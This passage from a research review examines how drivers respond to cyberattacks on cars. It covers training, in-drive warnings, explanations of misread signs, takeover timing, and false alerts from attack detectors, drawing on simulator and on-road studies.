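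The training used the 3M method ("mistake, mitigation, mastery"), which driving instructors had already used to teach people to anticipate hazards. It took 10 to 15 minutes and had 12 slides. Two slides described real incidents, two explained why vehicles are vulnerable and what an attacker might gain, and two covered what an attack can do and how to respond. Five test slides followed, each with a scene and a question, such as what the driver would do if the car changed lanes by itself. If trainees made a mistake, the experimenter gave them the correct response, such as checking their surroundings, slowing down or pulling over. They finished a scene once they had identified the best response. The last slide repeated the advice.

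That sample question describes the third attack almost exactly, so trained drivers had practiced the answer to one of the three tests a few minutes before taking it.

The warnings came about five seconds after each attack began, as an image on the dashboard and a spoken message lasting about two seconds. For the siren and the dashboard lights, the message was "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused". For the weaving car, it was "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over". Neither message mentions an attack, even though the ten drivers in the team's 2019 simulator study had wanted to be told clearly what had happened as well as what to do.

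The table shows how much drivers slowed on average, calculated from the speeds Wang and colleagues report. Each column combines two of the four groups, so half the drivers in the "Warning" column had also received training.

| Average drop in speed (mph) | Training | No training | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False siren | 12.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Flashing dashboard lights | 6.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
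| Car weaving between lanes | 14.7 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 9.4 |

Only two of these six comparisons were statistically significant. Trained drivers slowed more in response to the dashboard lights, which untrained drivers practically ignored, and warned drivers slowed more when the car was weaving. The other differences may be real, but the groups were too small to tell. The reported degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis of the weaving car included only 22 of the 32 drivers, which would make its groups even smaller.

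Training had a clearer effect on pulling over. The odds of pulling over were about 6.6 times higher with training, and about 52 times higher with training and warnings together, than in the group that received neither. The second figure is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, of about 6 to 475. Warnings alone had no reliable effect. Parker and colleagues found that drivers looked at the warnings whenever they appeared but did not necessarily act on them.

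In the siren drive, some people pulled over until the noise stopped, then drove on and pulled over again when it restarted. This would be sensible if an ambulance were passing, but it is a strange response when someone may have tampered with the car.

Training also had a possible drawback. Trained drivers had just been advised to check their surroundings, but after the siren began they checked their mirrors or changed the number of hands on the wheel 4.6 times on average, compared with 8.3 times for untrained drivers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training led people to slow down at once without looking around, which could be dangerous with another car close behind.

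The results on hard braking are difficult to accept. Trained drivers in the weaving car reportedly spent 35 per cent of the period after the attack, which averaged 27 seconds, decelerating at more than 0.45 g. That is about nine seconds, but braking that hard would stop a car travelling at 39 mph in about four. The video analysis also found only about four instances of drivers slamming on the brakes. The measure therefore does not help to decide between training and warnings.

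In the driving-style paper, trained drivers first reacted nearly nine seconds sooner than untrained drivers, while warnings had no significant association with reaction time. But the reaction times combine different behaviors, because a glance at the dashboard counted as a reaction in the siren and dashboard drives, while only pulling over counted when the car was weaving.

### What an instruction adds

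Lanigan (2025), in *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, tested how an instruction affected drivers' responses to a cyberattack on a real road. Fifty people drove a medium-sized truck, similar to a rental moving truck, on a 20-mile route in Colorado with a researcher in the passenger seat. About halfway along, on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and room to pull over, the researcher triggered an attack on the instrument panel. The speedometer needle dropped to zero, all the warning lights came on and a tone beeped twice a second. The steering and brakes still worked normally. If the driver kept going, the attack ended after 60 seconds.

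Seventeen drivers were told nothing about an attack, and they took an average of 30.3 seconds to react. Sixteen were told that an attack was possible and that they should respond as they normally would, and they averaged 16.1 seconds. The other 17 were told about the threat and given a three-step protocol, which was to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over. They averaged 7.5 seconds.

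All 17 drivers who had the protocol stopped. Of the drivers given no information, five of the six professionals stopped, but only one of the 11 others did. Non-professionals travelled an average of 828 metres during the attack without information and 224 metres with the protocol. The professionals' high stopping rate suggests that experience with large vehicles can partly substitute for instruction, at least when the instruments fail.

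The perfect stopping rate probably overstates what an instruction would achieve in everyday driving, because these drivers had just learned what the researcher wanted them to do and the researcher was sitting next to them. Lanigan filled the uninformed group first and assigned people at random only to the other two, so comparisons with the uninformed group were not fully randomised. The journal article *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* reports the same experiment, with no additional participants.

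Lanigan and Wang and colleagues drew different conclusions from their experiments. Lanigan argues that drivers need explicit instructions, not just awareness. Wang and colleagues argue that simply telling people what to do may not be effective and that giving them more information is more compelling. They reason that their training explained attacks while their warnings only gave instructions. But the warnings for two of the three attacks contained no instruction, and the only message that told drivers to slow down was also the only one that reliably made them slow down more. Wang and colleagues' results therefore fit Lanigan's explanation at least as well as their own.

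The fit doesn't prove this, because the message changed along with the attack. Drivers may have obeyed the instruction in the weaving car because the danger was obvious, and might have ignored the same instruction when a dashboard light was flashing. A better test would pair each attack with each message.

The timing of advice matters separately from its content. Advice given before the drive takes no time during the attack, but drivers must remember it and recognise when to use it. It seems to have helped most with the dashboard lights, which drivers would have ignored without training. A warning during the attack doesn't rely on memory, but it requires an attack detector and uses up some of the time drivers have to respond. Such a warning helped when the car was already weaving and drivers needed to know what to do. The truck protocol was given in advance, so its success is weak evidence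 that the same three steps would work if displayed during an attack.

In both experiments, people drove soon after receiving the advice, whereas a real driver might receive training once and face an attack years later, if ever. Neither experiment included an altered sign or traffic light, so the results may not apply to attacks that leave the car running smoothly while it makes a dangerous mistake.

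### Training and explanations in automated driving

Ban and Jeon's *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* describes the Massachusetts experiment as a study of Level 3 automation, but the experiment's participants drove manually. There is much less evidence from automated driving.

The closest test of 3M is Petkac's thesis, *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*. It randomly assigned people to a 3M programme about attacks during automated driving or to a placebo programme, then exposed them to behavioural, system and informational attacks in a simulator. The 3M group looked more often at information relevant to the attacks and controlled the vehicle more steadily than the placebo group. The placebo improves on the Massachusetts design, in which untrained drivers had no session, because it makes extra time with an experimenter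 a less likely cause of the difference.

The finding that drivers looked at the right part of the scene is useful because the Massachusetts trainees checked their surroundings less. But eye movements and steady control do not show whether drivers judged the event to be an attack or took over in time. Petkac reports the benefits only for the programme as a whole, so the results do not show whether it helped more with one type of attack than another.

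The Level 3 study by Li and colleagues tested explanations rather than training, and each participant also experienced automation of varying reliability. Preliminary results suggest that explanations helped situation awareness more in some attacks than in others, but do not yet show that they produced faster or safer takeovers. Different people faced each attack, so some of the variation could also come from differences between the groups.

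*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator dataset that does not involve attacks, covers 64 people who used either a basic or an explanatory display in a Level 3 car. The explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time, whether or not the takeover was planned. A small reduction could have gone undetected in a sample of that size, but the result does not support the idea that people act sooner when they understand more.

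Practice with failures may teach drivers something that training slides do not. Ban and Jeon describe a 2019 experiment by Louw and colleagues in which a Level 3 system repeatedly failed without asking the driver to take over. At first, drivers stared at the instrument panel and were slow to look back at the road. After several failures, they looked less at the panel and more at the parts of the road that mattered. These were ordinary failures rather than attacks, but drivers would need to shift their gaze in the same way during an attack.

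### The time budget of a takeover

The time budget for a takeover is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when the driver can still avoid the danger. Within it, the driver has to notice the alert, look up, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out.

Ban and Jeon measured how quickly people responded to messages in a simulated Level 4 car travelling at 55 mph. The 45 participants had to press a pedal when a message appeared with a beep. They took 3.79 seconds on average with no other task, 4.57 seconds while typing on a laptop, and 4.62 seconds while typing and playing a spoken word game. The difference is less certain than the reported test suggests, because the test treated 270 presses from 45 people as independent.

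Pressing a pedal is also less than a full takeover. The press could stand for braking, confirming a takeover, acknowledging the alert or restarting the screen, and nobody had to steer. The messages were about 25 words long and would take roughly six seconds to read at a normal four words a second, so most people probably pressed before finishing the message. Their response times also did not differ significantly between safety-related and trivial messages, as one would expect if they were reacting mainly to the beep.

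An invented example shows when reading takes more time than it saves. A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stop sign that its software has missed. The attack detector alerts the driver 80 metres before the stop line. With firm braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 4.6 seconds of the alert. One display gives only an alert, another adds the words "Stop sign", and a third adds a ten-word sentence. The times in the table are assumptions.

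| Step (seconds) | Alert only | Alert and two words | Alert and ten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Read the explanation | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Look up at the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Understand what is wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose to brake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move a foot to the brake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total before braking | 3.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Where the car stops | 12 m before the line | 20 m before the line | 8 m past the line |

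Both explanations save the driver one second of searching the scene. The two-word label takes half a second to read, so the driver responds half a second sooner overall. The sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read, which delays the response by 1.5 seconds, and the car crosses the line at about 36 km/h. An explanation speeds up the response only if reading it takes less time than it saves in understanding the situation and choosing what to do.

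The ten-word sentence can still work better than the bare alert if the problem is hard to find. Suppose that a driver with a bare alert would need four seconds to work out what was wrong, and that the alert comes 90 metres before the line. The driver then has to start braking within 5.3 seconds. Braking starts after 6.2 seconds with the bare alert, which is too late, and after 5.2 seconds with the sentence, which is just in time.

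Real drivers may read for much longer than in the example. Ban and Jeon report that in a 2023 experiment by Payre and colleagues, some drivers looked at a ransomware message on the car's screen for more than 12 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in 12 seconds.

Detection also takes up some of the time available to the driver. The Massachusetts warnings began about five seconds into the attack and took another two seconds to play. At 35 mph, a car covers about 110 metres in those seven seconds. That delay is acceptable for a flashing dashboard light, but in the stop-sign example it would use up all the available time before the driver responded.

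An instruction learned in advance could help most here. A driver who has learned to brake first and look for the cause afterwards can skip much of the work of understanding the situation and choosing a response, but will also brake when the alert is false.

### When taking over is the wrong response

Taking over works if the driver has better information about the road than the car has and if the wheel and pedals still respond. Both are usually true when the car misreads an altered stop sign and the driver is paying attention. In other attacks, one or both may not be true.

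An execution attack can make the driver's controls unreliable. When the Massachusetts car began to weave, large steering movements were made by seven of the eight drivers without training or warnings, all eight who received only warnings, and five of eight in each of the two trained groups. The differences were not statistically reliable, but most drivers in every group reacted this way, so steering against the interference seems to be a natural response. If the interference stopped suddenly, a driver steering hard against it could swerve the other way.

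Slowing down is usually a better first move than a sharp turn, because any later error then happens at a lower speed. But it requires working brakes, and a driver told to "slow down and pull over" has no alternative if they fail. Wang and colleagues list other suitable responses, including using the hazard lights, shutting down network services, calling for help and, only after pulling over, switching off the engine. Switching off the engine while the car is moving can remove power assistance for the steering and brakes.

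Whether a driver can counter an attack on the steering also depends on the car's design. If a mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, the driver may be able to overpower an unwanted steering input. In a car with electronic steering and no such column, software passes the driver's input to the wheels, and an attack on that software could block or alter that input. The security measure mentioned earlier that locks the steering wheel would also prevent the driver from steering.

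Even when the controls work, a driver's action can conflict with an automatic safety system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on the perception of a widely used driver-assistance system. It found that timely action by drivers and automatic safety systems was important in preventing accidents, but that these interventions can conflict and designers need to resolve this. For example, a driver might accelerate to clear a junction just as automatic emergency braking stops the car in the middle of it.

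A person busy with another task may also know too little about the road to drive safely. In Ban and Jeon's simulator, people with no other task scored 84 per cent on situation awareness, while those who were typing scored about 29 per cent. If the attack has affected only the entertainment screen, giving such a person control could create a new danger. It might be safer for the car to stop itself gradually, if its perception, steering and brakes are working properly.

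Sometimes the driver's response is what the attacker wants. One of Ban and Jeon's simulated attacks falsified the speedometer reading, so the car told the driver to slow down. A driver who braked hard in fast traffic would be obeying a message the attacker had caused.

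## What makes an explanation of an attack useful or misleading?

A warning of an attack is easier to check when it is specific and concerns something the person can see. Someone told that "the car reads this stop sign as a speed limit" can look at the sign, but "cyberattack suspected" gives them nothing in particular to compare with the road. Similarly, a driver who sees a falsified speedometer reading could avoid braking by mistake by comparing it with the speed of the surrounding traffic.

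Suppose a passenger approaching the crossroads with the patched stop sign gets the first message. If they see nothing unusual, they can't tell whether the alert is false or they looked in the wrong place. With the second message, they can check the sign. If it is a stop sign, the car is about to make a dangerous mistake, whatever the cause. If it is a speed-limit sign, the message is wrong.

Passengers can often check a symptom of an attack but rarely its cause. A passenger can see at a glance whether the car has misread the sign, but not whether somebody is attacking the car. Patches would suggest tampering, but the sign would look normal if the alteration were too faint for the human eye or if a software fault had made the car misread a clean sign.

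To help people tell an attack from a fault, an explanation has to include evidence that would differ between the two. If the car misread this sign but read the previous ten correctly, the problem probably lies with the sign. If it has misread every sign since a lorry splashed mud over the camera, the lens is probably dirty. Telling the passenger that only this sign is affected would make tampering more plausible, and the passenger could partly check this by watching how the car responds to the next sign. This is still only a clue, because a badly worn sign can also confuse the software, and an attack on the camera would affect every sign.

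The message about the stop sign also leaves out where the correct reading came from. If it came from a map, "The map shows a stop sign here, but the camera reads a speed limit" would be more accurate, and it would let the passenger know that either source could be wrong.

### When the explanation comes

Unlike the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the next four studies were about explanations of ordinary automated driving or takeovers, and none tested whether people could detect an attack. They do show how people respond to the timing, detail and correctness of explanations.

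In *Look who’s talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and in a third, it did so within a second afterwards. In the fourth, it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

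People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explanations in general did not reliably raise trust, since average trust across the drives with explanations before and after the action was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives. Participants rated the car as less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained itself and then acted.

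Each condition had its own set of events, so some of the difference in trust may have come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations. For example, the drive with explanations afterwards included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with explanations beforehand included a change of route to avoid heavy traffic.

Early explanations could help passengers notice an attack, though raising trust is not the goal during one. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds. If it announced "Continuing, speed limit 45" that far ahead of a stop sign, a watchful passenger could spot the contradiction before the car reached the junction. The car's routine explanations could expose an attack that its attack detector had missed. An explanation given a second after the action would come too late to prevent it.

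Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, studied timing in takeovers. Their 23 participants played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards a construction zone, where another vehicle was behaving dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the critical point signalled that they had to take over. In two of the four conditions, a spoken message came 15 seconds before the beep. Each participant experienced all four conditions, ranked them and rated the time pressure they felt.

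| What the driver heard | Mean rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Advance notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Advance notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Most of the improvement in the rankings came from the earlier notice. Adding an explanation to the notice did not significantly change the ranking, and average time pressure was about twice as high as with the notice alone. Thirteen people ranked the combination first, but eight commented that it took too long or contained too much information. When the explanation came after the beep, one participant understood the need to take over but then forgot because the explanation distracted them.

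One of the explanations, 35 words long, warned that a red car had changed lanes three times in ten seconds and added that its driver might be ill or drunk. Participants could check the lane changes by watching the car, but the comment about the driver was a guess about the cause, and nobody needed it to decide to keep clear. A display that adds "possible cyberattack" to a description of a misread sign also combines something people can check with a guess about its cause.

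Wiehr and colleagues suggest that an explanation may draw attention away from the takeover because drivers try to verify it. This is a problem for attack explanations, which are largely meant to give people something to verify. Checking takes time beyond that spent reading or listening, so a useful explanation needs to refer to something the driver can find at a glance and would have to look at anyway.

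The study could not show whether any of the messages made takeovers safer. Its results are ratings and interview comments, and the pandemic stopped recruitment at less than half of the planned 48 participants. People may also prefer a message other than the one that helps them most. Du and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues in which people drove most safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, but responded most positively to hearing only why.

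A 30-second warning will also be impossible in many attacks. Wiehr and colleagues note that a car travels roughly 300 to 800 metres in that time at normal city speeds, and that it cannot predict so far ahead that somebody nearby will run a red light. A detector that compares the camera image with a map has the same problem, because it has nothing to compare until the camera can read the sign.

### Vague explanations and wrong ones

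Designers could avoid many wrong explanations by using vague terms. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested the effects of this with 39 people, who rode in a simulated Level 4 car using virtual-reality headsets. Each person took three drives of about four minutes. In one, the car used general terms such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign", which concealed any recognition errors. In the other two, it named exactly what it had recognised. One of 22 explanations was wrong in one of these drives, and 12 of 24 were wrong in the other. The car drove correctly in all three drives.

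Participants pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each drive, they rated their experience on seven-point scales and commented on the explanations.

| Result for each drive | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Mean anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
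| Mean wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Mean button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Comments that explanations were implausible | 5 of 39 | 3 of 39 | 25 of 39 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. The vague explanations did hide errors, and one participant thought the general terms showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were correct. This is a serious drawback for detecting attacks, because a passenger told that the car is stopping for a "traffic sign" hears the same message whether the car has recognised a red light or mistaken something else for one.

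When half of the explanations were wrong, people became more anxious and pressed the button more often. Some also drew a sensible conclusion about the car. After it described green traffic lights as switched off, one participant wanted more control at junctions, reasoning that a person could better judge whether a light was working. The car's driving gave no sign of the problem, so only the explanations could have revealed it.

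An attack on a single sign would probably produce one wrong explanation among many correct ones, which is closer to the drive with one error. People pressed the button least often in that drive, and only three comments called the explanations implausible. But in that error the car mistook an ordinary car for a van, which a passenger could reasonably ignore or not notice. The result doesn't show whether people would also overlook a single error about a stop sign.

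The online experiment in *What did my car say?* varied how much of an explanation was wrong. Each participant watched clips of nine driving situations, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds, with three versions of the explanation. The first version was fully correct, for example that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The second gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third got both wrong, so the car announced that it was merging right for a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian.

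On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 when explanations were correct, 3.68 when they gave a wrong reason and 2.84 when they also gave a wrong action. People preferred relying on the car to taking control in about 37, 24 and 16 per cent of responses, respectively. When the wrong action given would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out, confidence was about half a point lower than for other wrong actions.

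The reaction behind these lower ratings would be useful during a perception attack, though it might look like an overreaction here because only the explanations changed. If a car announces a speed limit where the passenger can see a stop sign, the passenger has good reason to lose confidence in its driving even before it makes a mistake.

The experiment probably made errors easier to spot than they would be in a real car. Two thirds of the clips contained an error, and participants saw the same situation with different explanations, which made the explanations easier to compare. Participants also had nothing to do but watch. The ratings show that wrong explanations affected people on average, but they don't show how many errors people caught.

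### How a car might produce the explanation

A car first needs evidence that its reading might be wrong. One possible source is a vision-language model, a type of AI that takes images and text as input and produces text. *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) tested such models on attacked images after training them for driving tasks but not on attacks. A conventional image classifier's accuracy fell from 94.88 per cent on clean images to 55.82 per cent on attacked ones, while two of the vision-language models, Qwen-VL and NVILA, achieved 82.93 and 98.04 per cent on attacked images.

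If the classifier reads a sign as a speed limit and the vision-language model reads it as a stop sign, the car can report that specific disagreement, and the passenger can resolve it by looking at the sign. The method fails if an attacker fools both models, because their readings then agree and no message appears.

The car also has to turn the evidence into an explanation and determine whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, proposed using a large language model for this. Their method analyses records after a drive rather than warning someone during it. Software condenses these records into a short text listing the type of road, speed, lane markings, signs, weather and time of day. The language model then checks the text for inconsistencies and explains its answer in a few sentences, drawing on the US manual for road signs and signals.

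The researchers tested nine models on 40 written scenarios, which another language model had generated from 12 sections of the manual and the researchers had reviewed by hand. Twenty scenarios followed the rules and 20 broke them, for example by placing a stop sign on a 65 mph highway. The best model, Gemini-1.5-flash, was wrong on three scenarios. Three other Gemini models were wrong on five each, and three mid-sized models from other families were wrong on seven each. The two smallest models were wrong on 18 and 20, about the same as guessing. All nine models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones might make fewer errors.

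Fernandez and colleagues state that their method distinguishes harmless sensor errors from manipulation, but none of their 40 test scenarios contained a sensor error. The harmless scenarios described proper signs in suitable places, so a model could get a perfect score by spotting misplaced signs, without identifying whether an attacker, a road crew or a dirty camera was responsible. Some labels are also debatable. One scenario labelled an attack described a school-zone sign at night with its beacon not flashing, which is what a driver would normally expect.

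The method also depends on the car's record. If the camera misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit on a road where 45 mph is normal, the record contains an ordinary speed limit and the language model has no inconsistency to find. It is more likely to catch a misreading that is out of place, as in the researchers' example of a school-zone limit altered from 25 to 45 mph.

The quality of an explanation was a poor guide to whether the verdict was right. The researchers scored each model's reasoning higher the closer its meaning was to an expert's. The smallest model scored 0.62 despite being wrong on 18 scenarios, while a much larger one scored 0.28 but was wrong on only seven. A model could also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues' presentation, one model correctly objected to the stop sign on the highway, but partly because it stood on the shoulder,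 even though stop signs normally stand at the side of the road.

Poor sensor data can also make explanations unreliable. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested an explanation-generating driving model in 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of sensor disturbance and found its reasoning fragile. The disturbances represented sensor degradation rather than attacks, but an explanation of an attack would also need to identify a malfunctioning camera correctly.

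### Can people catch a wrong explanation?

A fluent but wrong explanation could persuade people that there is an attack when there isn't one. Suppose the road authority removed a stop sign last week and the map still shows it. The display reads "Stop sign missing, possible tampering". The passenger sees that the sign is missing and wrongly takes this as confirmation of tampering, because they can't check why it is missing.

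A wrong explanation could also hide a real attack. If somebody has put stickers on a sign and the display reads "Camera dirty, sign recognition reduced", the passenger can blame the camera for anything odd the car does next and may not look at the sign. The earlier studies of unaided drivers suggest that many people already assume strange behaviour is a fault, and this message would support that assumption.

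Some evidence for this concern comes from other kinds of automated system. *What did my car say?* cites work by Cabitza and colleagues, who found that people without expert knowledge tended to miss errors in explanations and to believe the system anyway. It also cites some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it.

Defenders of explanations can reply that a wrong explanation is easy to reject if people can check it. If the display reads "The stop sign ahead has stickers on it" and the sign is clean, a glance at the sign shows that the message is wrong. Such checks are easier in driving than in medicine, because most adults can recognise a stop sign but few could check an explanation of a diagnosis. The results from Omeiza and colleagues partly support this reply, since participants readily criticised explanations that did not match what they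 saw.

But those participants were listening for mistakes, and the mistakes concerned visible things such as cyclists and traffic lights. Looking at the road can show passengers that an explanation misdescribes what is there, but not that it gives the wrong cause, as with the removed stop sign. Designers could reduce this danger by having the vehicle report the mismatch between the road and the map without giving a cause, as in "No stop sign where the map shows one". The passenger would then know to be careful at the junction without having to decide whether anyone had tampered with the sign.

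An experiment could test how well checking an explanation protects people from being misled by false alerts. Participants would ride through junctions while doing another task and receive an alert with no reason, a reason they could check, or a reason they could not check, such as "Unusual activity in the vision system". Some alerts would be false, and their reasons would be wrong either about the road sign or only about the cause. If checking works, participants should report fewer attacks after false alerts with checkable reasons than after false alerts with no reason. If fluent explanations persuade people even when they can be checked, participants should report more.

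The experiment would also need real attacks that the display blames on a fault. If people missed these attacks more often than attacks with no message, that would show that an innocent explanation can hide an attack. Recording where people looked would help explain the errors, because someone who never looked at the sign needs a different remedy from someone who looked at it and still believed the display.

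## What do false alarms do to detection?

An explanation that drivers can check may help them reject a false alert, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alerts. That number depends on the detector and on how rare attacks are. If almost all driving is free of attacks, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will give far more false alerts than true ones.

### Why most alerts would be false

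Let p be the base rate, the share of driving situations in which an attack is under way. Let H be the share of attacks that trigger an alert, and F the share of attack-free situations that trigger one. Out of all situations, a fraction pH produces a true alert and a fraction (1 − p)F produces a false one. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives values for H and F. It studies collaborative perception, in which nearby vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect things hidden from its own sensors. A malicious participant can send data that make another car detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss a real one. To catch these attacks, the paper's detector, CAD, has each vehicle share a map of which areas around it are free, occupied or unknown. CAD then looks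 for contradictions, such as a detected car in an area that another vehicle's sensors show to be empty. In simulated traffic, it detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent.

Suppose one in every 10,000 situations involves an attack. This base rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. A million situations would include 100 attacks, and CAD would detect about 92 of them. It would also give 29,997 false alerts in the 999,900 situations without an attack, so only about one alert in 329 would be true. A driver who encountered 30 situations an hour, also an invented figure, would get a false alert almost every hour and a true one about every 364 hours.

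The table shows how the share of true alerts changes with the base rate. The detection rate is 91.5 per cent throughout.

| Base rate | True alerts if F is 3% | True alerts if F is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8% |

An experiment in which half the clips contain an attack belongs in the top row. Its participants would soon learn that alerts are nearly always right, whereas drivers on real roads would probably learn that nearly all alerts are false.

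Detecting more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are true. At the lowest base rate, that share would rise only from one in 329 to one in 301 even if CAD detected every attack. For half of the alerts to be true at that base rate, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 3 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

These results depend on which published rates one uses. In their detailed results, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report detection rates of about 81 to 84 per cent and false-positive rates of 2.0 to 5.6 per cent for the attacks they designed themselves. At the same base rate, between one alert in 240 and one in 690 would be true. The false-positive rate was also about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, because small errors in the shared maps matter more for small objects.

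A bigger problem is that the rates are for individual frames rather than driving situations. A frame covers one sweep of the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and lasts about a tenth of a second. If 3 per cent of frames in ordinary driving triggered an alert, a warning light would come on about 18 times a minute. A real display would have to show a warning only after several suspicious frames.

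Waiting for several suspicious frames before giving an alert could greatly reduce false alerts, but the benefit depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If a situation lasted three frames, all three had to look suspicious, and the errors were independent, the false-alert rate would fall from 3 per cent to 0.0027 per cent and the detection rate to 77 per cent. About three quarters of alerts would then be true, even with one attack per 10,000 situations. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because most of CAD's false positives arose when the perception software located a real object inaccurately, and it would probably still do so a tenth of a second later. The share of alerts that are true must therefore lie somewhere between one in 329 and three in four, and the published rates don't show where.

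Filtering alerts by the object's distance is another way to remove false ones. More than 80 per cent of CAD's false positives were over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, while all the simulated attacks took place within 30 metres of the targeted car. A display that ignored distant alerts could raise the share of true alerts to about one in 67 without missing any of those attacks.

Two features of the test make CAD's alerts look more informative about attacks than they would be on the road. The researchers ran the detector on frames that contained an attack, so the test did not measure how often it gives alerts in ordinary traffic. They also counted the detector as correct when it caught an ordinary perception fault, so many of its "true" alerts would involve no attack.

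Attackers can also change their methods. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested CAD and other existing defences against a subtler attack that slightly shifts a real vehicle's apparent position. They detected fewer than 13 per cent of these attacks. A new defence detected 58 to 84 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If one situation in 10,000 involved an attack, only about one in 600 to 860 of the new defence's alerts would be true.

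### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Researchers distinguish two ways people depend on alarms. Compliance is acting when an alert appears, and reliance is taking silence as a sign that all is well and so paying less attention to the road. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) proposed these as two possible dimensions of trust in a warning system. Meyer then used the distinction in a broader analysis of responses to warnings, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

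Drivers who get many false alerts learn to discount all alerts, so they respond more slowly or not at all. Drivers who see the detector miss hazards learn not to rely on its silence, so they watch the road more closely. A driver can therefore ignore every alert and still assume the road is safe when the detector is silent, which is dangerous during an attack.

At the assumed base rate, only one CAD alert in 329 is true, and only one in about 114,000 situations without an alert contains an attack. A driver who ignored the alerts and relaxed when there were none would therefore almost always be right, which encourages both behaviors.

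Drivers tend to comply less with alerts after repeated false ones. This is called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he called. Shlomo Breznitz used the phrase as the title of a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. The effect can be reasonable, since a driver who has checked the road after 300 alerts and found nothing has good reason to doubt the next one. Responding may still be worthwhile, however, if a missed attack does hundreds of times more harm than a needless stop.

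Doubt can be harmful even if the driver eventually responds to the alert. In the earlier stop-sign example, the driver had to start braking within 4.6 seconds and took 3.7 seconds with a bare alert. A driver who expected another false alert and spent one more second finishing a text message would brake too late.

Existing collision warnings give some idea of how drivers treat alerts they don't need. Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* draws on studies of everyday driving in which about half of forward-collision alarms were unnecessary, and drivers responded to those minimally or not at all. This may not be the cry-wolf effect, because a driver who can already see that the car in front is turning off has no reason to brake. It does show that drivers judge alarms by what they can see on the road, which is harder to do when an attack leaves no visible trace.

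The reason for a false alert may also matter. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, used "false alarm" for a random activation unrelated to any threat. In the unnecessary alarms that Kass describes, by contrast, the system had detected the kind of situation it was designed to detect. An alert at a junction where the road authority had just removed a stop sign would be similar. Drivers might forgive it more readily than an alert on an empty motorway, because they could see what had caused it.

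False alerts often seem to harm people's performance and trust more than misses do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several studies that found this, but notes that most of them used difficult detection tasks, so people often failed to notice the misses. When another study made both kinds of error easy to see, the two had similar effects on trust.

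For attacks on vehicles, the effect of a detector's errors on trust depends on which errors the passenger can see. If the car runs a stop sign without an alert, the miss is obvious. If it follows false route guidance without an alert, the passenger may never find out, but will still see every false alert. The passenger would then trust the alerts less but be just as willing to assume that no alert means no attack, whatever the detector's actual mix of errors.

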